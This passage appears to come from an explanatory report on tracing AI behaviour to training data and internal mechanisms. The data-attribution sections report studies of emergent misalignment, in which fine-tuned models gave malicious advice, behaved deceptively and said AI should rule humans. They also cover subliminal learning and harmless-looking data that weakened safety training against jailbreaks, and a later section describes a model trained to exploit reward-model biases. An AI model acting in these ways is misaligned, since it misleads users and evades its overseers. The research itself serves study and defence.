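An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without retraining. It calculates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more or less, then extrapolates to removing that example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

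Let θ stand for all the parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, which is the penalty that training tries to lower. With n examples, training minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). If one example z receives a small extra weight ε, training minimises this instead:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum every slope is zero. The new best parameters θ(ε) therefore satisfy

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

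The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian of the average loss, a table that records how fast each slope changes when each parameter moves. In other words, it measures curvature. Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n. Now let f(θ) be the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the chatbot writes "safe". By the chain rule,

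change in f on removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost term, the training-example gradient ∇L(z, θ), measures how hard the example pulls on each parameter. An example that the model fits perfectly doesn't pull at all. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. The movement is small where the other examples hold the parameters in place, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. The query gradient ∇f(θ) measures how much the output changes when each parameter moves. The ᵀ means that each entry of the query gradient is multiplied by the movement of the matching parameter, and the products are added up.

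For the two-point fit, using half the squared error as the loss simplifies the slopes and leaves the best w at 1.6. The losses are ½(w − 2)² and ½(2w − 3)². At w = 1.6 their slopes are −0.4 and +0.4, which cancel, as they must at a minimum. Their curvatures are 1 and 4, so the average curvature H is 2.5. For the first point, the formula gives ½ × (1/2.5) × (−0.4) = −0.08. The output at x = 3 is 3w, so its query gradient is 3.

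| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated shift in w | True shift in w | Estimated shift in output at x = 3 | True shift in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.24 | −0.3 |
| (2, 3) | +0.4 | +0.08 | +0.4 | +0.24 | +1.2 |

Both estimates have the right sign, but the second is a fifth of the true value. The formula also gives the two points equal influence, although one has four times the effect of the other. These errors occur because the formula uses the curvature from before the point was removed. With both points, the total curvature is 5, so a pull of 0.4 moves w by 0.08. Without (2, 3), the curvature is 1, so the same pull moves w by 0.4.

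This error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the data contained 1,000 copies of each point, removing one copy of (2, 3) would reduce the total curvature from 5,000 to 4,996, and the estimate would be wrong by less than 0.1 per cent.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a model that meets these conditions, a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images. The predicted effect of removing a single image closely matched the effect of retraining without it.

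Neural networks meet neither condition. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss has many valleys and flat stretches. The curvature is zero along a flat stretch, so inverting the Hessian amounts to dividing by zero. Researchers therefore add a small positive number to the curvature, a fix called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how far the estimates then depart from retraining, and traced the gap to five sources. Two are ordinary calculation errors, which turned out to be small. The other three arise because the formula and the retraining describe different events:

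- Retraining from random numbers may end in another valley, while the formula describes a model that starts from its finished parameters.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and retraining has no such restraint.
- If the original training stopped early, further training without the example also improves the fit to everything else, and this has nothing to do with the missing example.

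In a neural network, the formula approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions near their present values. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still says the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents Bae and colleagues' reformulation as one of the classical remedies.

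The local question is useful for finding mislabelled examples, which was one of its original purposes. It is less useful for explaining how training led to an action. An engineer who asks whether the chatbot would have recommended the mixture if a certain web page had never existed is asking about a full training run without that page, and a correct answer to the local question may be wrong about the result of that run.

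The Hessian can also be too large to store, let alone invert. For a network with 10 billion parameters, it has 10²⁰ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. This made the calculation possible for models with up to about 50 billion parameters. Faster methods leave out the curvature and check whether the training gradient and the query gradient point the same way.

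Some researchers avoid assuming that training ended at a minimum by following the training run itself. They estimate how the final model would differ if one example had been missing from one update of the parameters. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier versions of this method assumed plain gradient descent, although developers almost always use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past slopes. They corrected the formula and measured how well its ranking of examples correlated with the true ranking from retraining, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model, and between 0.28 and 0.67 for the larger Llama 3.2-1B. For one image network it fell to 0.09. The estimates got worse as the training steps got larger, because each step adds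 an error and the errors accumulate over the run.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) look for the training passages that most influenced a text generated by a language model. They train the finished model for a few steps towards the text, and separately for a few steps away from it, then rank training passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. The method assumes that influence is mutual, so that the passages most affected by training on the text are also the ones that most influenced it. To check this, they retrained a small model of literary prose without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages, at most 0.6 per cent of the data. The loss on the generated text rose more than it did after removing passages picked by rival methods. The check covered only four generated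 texts, but few studies of language models retrain from scratch at all.

### Fifty documents for one fact

Suppose fifty web pages falsely state that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, and a chatbot learns this claim from them. If developers remove any one page and retrain, the chatbot still learns the claim from the other forty-nine, and its reply hardly changes. Each page therefore has a leave-one-out effect near zero, although the fifty pages together cause the reply. A better approximation can't solve this problem of redundancy, because even the exact leave-one-out effects would be near zero.

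In the fit with 1,000 copies of each point, removing one copy of (2, 3) moves w by 0.00008. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 0.08, but removing all 1,000 copies moves w by 0.4, five times as much. Investigators could test groups of documents instead of single ones, but even fifty pages form more than a quadrillion possible groups.

Many researchers therefore judge attribution methods instead by whether they rank documents that state a fact near the top. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each of 40 factual questions per model, they ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. A document containing the answer appeared among the top 500 for 55 per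 cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger.

The design probably explains part of the shortfall. The 5 million documents were a sample, which may have missed the decisive page. The larger model's questions were also more obscure (one was about when the Beinecke Library opened), and each model had answered half of its questions wrongly, so it may never have learned some of the facts. A bigger sample would have taken a great deal of computing, because ranking all the data for a single question takes about as much as pretraining.

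Ruis and colleagues also asked the models to solve simple mathematical problems. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 7.4 per cent of the problems with the smaller model and for none with the larger. Explanations of the method appeared instead. For each of 20 problems about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included one that gave the procedure in code or as a formula, and documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others. Each document also contributed less than it did for factual questions.

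If the bleach advice came from a general habit of reassuring people, a search for a page containing that advice would find nothing. Ruis and colleagues ranked only pretraining data, so their rankings would also miss any conversations from later training that had taught the habit.

### Tests with known answers

When a method fails to find the expected document, it is often unclear whether the method or the expectation is wrong. Two studies from late 2026 addressed this by controlling what a model could have learned from each part of its training data.

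Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model made-up facts. Some were about invented functions that always return the same value, and others were about arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The model could only have learned these facts from the documents that state them. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently, and counted how many of the right documents each attribution method ranked at the top. For a fact with 50 documents, a method has a recall of 1 if those documents fill the first 50 places.

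In the tests with invented functions, redundancy sharply reduced the recall of TRAK, a widely used method that compresses the gradients before comparing them. Its recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. EK-FAC's recall fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45, while every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35 throughout. When Yu and colleagues added distractors, documents that imitate the wording of the question but concern some other function, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. In the tests with sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, an old search formula that counts shared words and weights them by rarity, did well in all these tests because the made-up names occurred only in the relevant documents.

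Yu and colleagues blame the failures on dilution. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the decisive token a probability of 0.99, the factor (1 − p) shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. The tokens that matter most then contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues instead used the negative log-odds as the loss, which drops the factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per fact, plus distractors, recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with token selection alone, to 0.35 with the new loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. On average across all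 their tests, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The factor (1 − p) does make sense in a leave-one-out score, which should be small when a model is already so certain of a token that one document more or less makes little difference. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor because they wanted to find the documents that jointly teach a fact, even though the score would no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect. That is probably the better goal for an engineer who wants to delete those documents, and a further test supports it. Using an existing set of real-world facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents as a group and retrained the model. With the standard score, accuracy fell by 8 per cent for documents chosen by TRAK and by 30 per cent for those chosen by EK-FAC. After the changes, it fell by 40 and 46 per cent respectively.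 However, the best number of tokens to count varied between tasks, and outside a test nobody has the right answers needed to choose it.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested grammar as well as facts. To study reflexives, they trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence like "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model preferred "himself" to "herself", it must have learned the difference from the removed sentences. They checked whether three attribution methods ranked those sentences highly, scoring each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

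On average, the methods favoured the removed sentences, but results for single questions were uneven. For one construction ("There are few cars" as against "There are all cars"), up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences had the relevant property. For reflexives, only 30 per cent did, though many of the others were related, in the way that "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "The boy hurt himself". BM25 found the reflexives perfectly.

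Facts were harder to trace. A sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. At best, 35 per cent of the ten most influential sentences were hits for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts, and 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. With one of the methods, 66 per cent of the Wikipedia model's most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, partly because the method gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text.

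These sentences may not all be errors. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences containing both names, along with many that mentioned only one of them, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. It lost 261 facts but gained others. For example, a model trained without mentions of Warsaw may stop confusing it with Prague and correctly name the capital of the Czech Republic. A model can apparently get many facts right from loose associations, so an influential sentence that doesn't state the fact might still be part of the reason for the answer. The experiment used small models and one training run per condition, and larger models may behave differently.

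Deleting the training examples that such scores rate as influential often works badly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied when models decline to answer a question that has no known answer. They used influence functions to pick 2.5 per cent of the sample conversations in a training set, then either deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained four models. The effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies in the same conversations, so that they declined or insisted on answering, changed the models' behaviour strongly and in the intended direction. It also had more effect than rewriting randomly chosen conversations. The influence functions had evidently picked out conversations that could be used to change the behaviour, but the failed deletions are evidence that most of the original replies had not individually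 caused it.

### Data that look nothing like the behaviour

In some experiments, researchers know which dataset changed a model because they trained it on that dataset themselves, yet nobody reading the data would have guessed the result.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned finished language models, meaning that they trained them further, on a small dataset of 6,000 programming answers with security holes, given to users who had not asked for insecure code. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or said that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in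 advance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and the effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. So the code alone can't be the cause. It also matters that the answers harm someone who asked for help. A filter that searches the data for hateful or violent text would find nothing to remove.

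Attribution methods can detect part of the connection. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of harmful replies from two models fine-tuned on insecure code with the gradients of the 6,000 insecure programming answers and 6,000 matching secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure answer scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one in 86.5 per cent of pairs for a Mistral model, but in only 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, which was one of the original models from 2025. Chance would give 50 per cent. The score of a single example is therefore almost worthless for the Qwen model, even though the dataset as a whole certainly caused the behaviour.

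Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success by tracing a trait, such as being "evil", instead of a single reply. Tracing a single reply tends to select training examples with similar wording. They instead measured each example's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. They fine-tuned models on an equal mix of harmless and harmful examples, removed the examples with the highest scores and trained again. The trait became substantially weaker in every setting, and their method beat ordinary influence functions on the same data. To use it, an engineer has to know beforehand which trait to look for.

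The fine-tuning data also explain only part of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the effect depended on a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been trained on the harmful data raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent. The small dataset apparently strengthened a pattern that the model had acquired earlier from an enormous amount of other text.

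It is still unclear why the change spreads so widely. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to be harmful in only the narrow task, but that general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution for the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) objects that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so the results don't show which is right. It also reports that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

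Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After a model was fine-tuned on these examples, attempts to get forbidden answers out of it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists and maths questions. Reddy and colleagues scored examples in a similar way to remove a fifth of a public dataset of 939,343. One type of attack succeeded up to 22 per cent less often against models trained on the rest. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems.

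Cloud and colleagues also described subliminal learning in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before. Someone reading the numbers would not be able to find the preference in them.

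*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for eagles passed to the student strongly at rank 64 but only weakly at rank 8. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for dolphins never passed. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

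The effect also depended on the system prompt. Under the best setting, a student model trained with the standard prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same prompt, and in 12.9 per cent when given no system prompt, not far above the 8.9 per cent for an untrained student.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may be slightly too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there. In the open models, the same numbers produce the love of eagles at one rank and hardly at all at another, so the explanation has to include both the data and the rank an engineer chose.

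Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the digits at which the teacher and the student would have made different choices. When training skipped those digits, the student did not acquire the preference. Those digits were quite a small part of the data, but no one could have found them by reading the numbers, because finding them required both models.

### Driving networks

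No published study appears to have traced a driving network's path to its training data. Existing attribution studies of driving trace the path to the scene in front of the car. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) measures how strongly three end-to-end planners rely on different parts of six camera images, and finds that certain patterns of over-reliance are associated with larger errors and a higher risk of collision. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from 210 road scenes one at a time and records how far the planned path of a vision-language-action model moves. Such a method might show whether the motorbike affected the taxi's path on the Old Kent Road, but it would not show which recorded drives led the network to react to motorbikes in that way.

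The closest work is in robotics. *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how much each human demonstration contributed to a robot's success. The researchers train the robot on the demonstrations, let it act and record how well it does, then keep the demonstrations that helped most. They found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. *TUCO* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to select simulated demonstrations for training robots that will work in the real world. Both methods choose data by its effect on a robot's overall performance, whereas an accident investigator wants to explain a single action.

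In principle, the formula would also work for a single action. For a network that gives every candidate path a cost, f could be the cost of waiting minus the cost of turning, and each z could be a recorded drive. No single drive would be likely to matter much, because a large fleet records many similar right turns. Simulated scenes and drives that the system itself produced would complicate the tracing further, because their content depends on earlier versions of the network and therefore on the data used to train those versions. The calculation also requires the network's parameters and training data, which an outside investigator could get only from the company that built the car.

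## Tracing an action to a mechanism inside the network

To find the mechanism behind the advice about bleach, an investigator needs only the parameters and the conversation up to the word "safe". A computer can repeat the calculation and record every intermediate number, but there are billions of them and none has a label. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

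### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one small unit in a layer. It multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to show the network many inputs and note which ones activate the neuron most, but this often gives a confusing answer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If this one is active, an investigator can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

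The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. Suppose a driving network has to represent three concepts with two neurons:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Motorbike | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Traffic light | −0.5 | −0.87 |

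The first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both a pedestrian and a traffic light, so that value alone doesn't distinguish them, but the values of the two neurons together do. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If all three are present, their activations add up to zero in both neurons, the same as for an empty road.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to name. Researchers train it on recorded activity from one place in the model, whose own parameters stay unchanged. It works in three steps:

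1. *Encode.* It multiplies the list of activations x by a matrix, which gives one score for every feature.
2. *Select.* It keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones.
3. *Reconstruct.* Each feature has its own list of numbers. The autoencoder multiplies these lists by the remaining scores and adds them up.

In symbols, with z for the features and x̂ for the reconstruction,

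z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)) and x̂ = W_dec z

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared distance between x and x̂ as small as possible. Nobody specifies what the features should mean. People name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

For the two neurons above, the three rows of the table can serve as both encoder and decoder. A motorbike alone gives the activity (1, 0) and scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With k = 1, only the motorbike feature remains, and the reconstruction is exact. A motorbike and a pedestrian together give the activity (0.5, 0.87) and scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With k = 2, the motorbike and pedestrian features correctly remain, but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the true size.

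Such reconstruction errors matter because the features explain the reconstruction and not the original activity. The errors can be measured by replacing the original activity with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model gets. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this with a single autoencoder usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In Bushnaq's view, reporting the change in loss on a linear scale, as many papers did, hid this damage. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when the loss is already low.

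An active feature may also have no effect on the output. To test this, researchers change the feature's value, let the rest of the calculation run and compare the outputs. They can inhibit a feature, amplify it (often called steering) or swap it for another. If inhibiting a motorbike feature makes a waiting car plan to turn, the feature helped keep it waiting. If nothing changes, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

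### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model their employer, Anthropic, then offered to customers. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer by memorising a similar sentence or by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

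A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network but doesn't show how one feature leads to the next. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so that its features can stand in for that step of the calculation. Using a transcoder instead seems to lose little accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two methods at three depths of an image-generating model and found transcoders as good as autoencoders or slightly better.

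The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the active ones. The strength of each link is the activity of the first feature times a weight, and the links leading into a feature add up to its total input. For example (the figures are invented), a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals, and −0.5 from everything else, which makes 3. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained these steps:

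1. The word "Dallas" activates Dallas features, and these activate Texas features.
2. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin".
4. Alongside these steps, the Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

The model apparently combined the two facts and used a shortcut as well. But the graph describes the transcoder's version of the calculation, which may differ from the original. The researchers therefore changed groups of features in Claude itself:

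| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas features weaken; the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the "capital" features | Capital-naming features weaken; Texas features hardly change |
| Inhibit the capital-naming features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

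The last result is the most convincing because the model gave the specific new answer that the graph predicted, whereas damaging almost any part of a network could spoil an answer. Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, states that models like Claude "aren't programmed directly by humans". This is right if "programmed" means given written instructions, since nobody wrote a rule that leads from Dallas to Texas. The experiment also shows that people can at least partly trace the mechanism behind some behaviour that nobody wrote.

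In a second case from the same paper, researchers had trained a model to mention chocolate in recipes even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Its training had also taught it about the biases of the network that scores replies. Features for these biases promoted the answer only weakly, while ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, promoted it more strongly. But inhibiting the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". Several mechanisms can therefore contribute to a single answer, and inhibiting a weak one can change the answer.

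### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate for an arbitrary chatbot reply could well be different. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, and the interventions take more time.

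The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains some of the losses. When the researchers replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 per cent of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To study a single prompt, they add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes". The output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. Removing unimportant features makes the graph about ten times smaller but loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain, and people then group and name the features by hand.

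The graphs also leave out most of what attention does. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention pattern fixed, so a graph shows which information moved but not why. In one test, the model was given the N and had to complete the abbreviation of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect its main effect was on the attention pattern. A later method, listed on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explains attention patterns through features and adds them to the graphs.

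### Single neurons again

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. If they are right, investigators could study a network directly, without the errors that an autoencoder or transcoder introduces.

Cammarata, who helped find the original example of superposition in 2019, now thinks that he and others misread it. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, counting each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools. He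 explains many odd combinations of functions as the result of a neuron gradually coming to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested similar claims on a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to. A language model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they considered repairable.

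Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. They call the effect on the model's abilities modest. Bushnaq argues that a small rise in loss can mean more than it seems to, but most of the model's performance clearly depends on a small share of its activity.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Even if an investigator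 could interpret each neuron, an explanation of the bleach advice might therefore still involve a large number of them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Some of the fine-tuned models showed emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, where reading the training data reveals little. The comparison helped auditors find hidden behaviour. Changing single neurons also steered models about as well as methods that require training.

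These results are only weeks old and come from open models. The blogger testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished models. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that the company has been in talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

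*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions have done this. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

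Laboratories disagree about how far to pursue complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards practical safety problems. Anthropic continues to develop autoencoders, including a new variant in its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026. The May 2026 edition reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering that feature will change behaviour. If confirmed, this would help investigators distinguish features that affect behaviour from those that merely have a clear name.

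### What the features of a driving network respond to

Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on their small end-to-end driving model. They used 384 features, at most 24 of which could be active at once, and focused on the last layer before the model generates its candidate paths.

The researchers first checked which features tend to be active in the same scenes. They found four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead and fast driving straight ahead. They then assigned each of 106,360 scenes to its most active group, which identified the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns.

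The route command is one of the model's inputs, so the result shows only that the autoencoder preserves the command in a form people can recognise. It does not show that the model inferred the route from the road.

To find out how much the camera contributes, Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two kinds of recent motion, standing still and driving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

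| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Recent motion | 24.0% |
| Route command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

Inputs have an effect "in combination" when the influence of one depends on another. For instance, an oncoming motorbike may change the features a lot if the command is to turn across its path, but hardly at all if the command is to drive straight on. In total, about two-thirds of the variation did not depend on the image.

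These shares don't mean that the model makes little use of the images when it drives. They depend on the values the researchers chose, and a bigger contrast in speed would probably have given motion a larger share. Variation is also a poor measure of importance. A feature active only when a motorbike is about to cross the car's path would add very little variation over 9,000 images, but it could determine where the car goes in that situation.

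Edited images give more direct evidence. An automatic system proposed changes to 615 of 1,000 scenes, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and an image generator made them. In one scene, replacing a green light with a red one strongly shifted a small set of features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. Some edits went wrong. In one, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so a change in the path could have had several causes.

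Finally, the researchers amplified single features. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes in which it was most active. Most features were less reliable. If a feature becomes more active when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appears, amplifying it should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to these objects and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

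The result was even worse for path curvature. For each feature, the researchers checked whether paths were more or less curved in scenes where it was active, and whether amplifying it changed the curvature in the same direction. It did so for only 40.3 per cent of features. An investigator who infers a feature's effect from the scenes in which it is active will therefore often be wrong.

### Suppressing features tied to bad driving

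Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to change how GTRS, an existing research model, drives. GTRS has a separate output for each part of its driving score, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights, so they could measure which features influenced each part.

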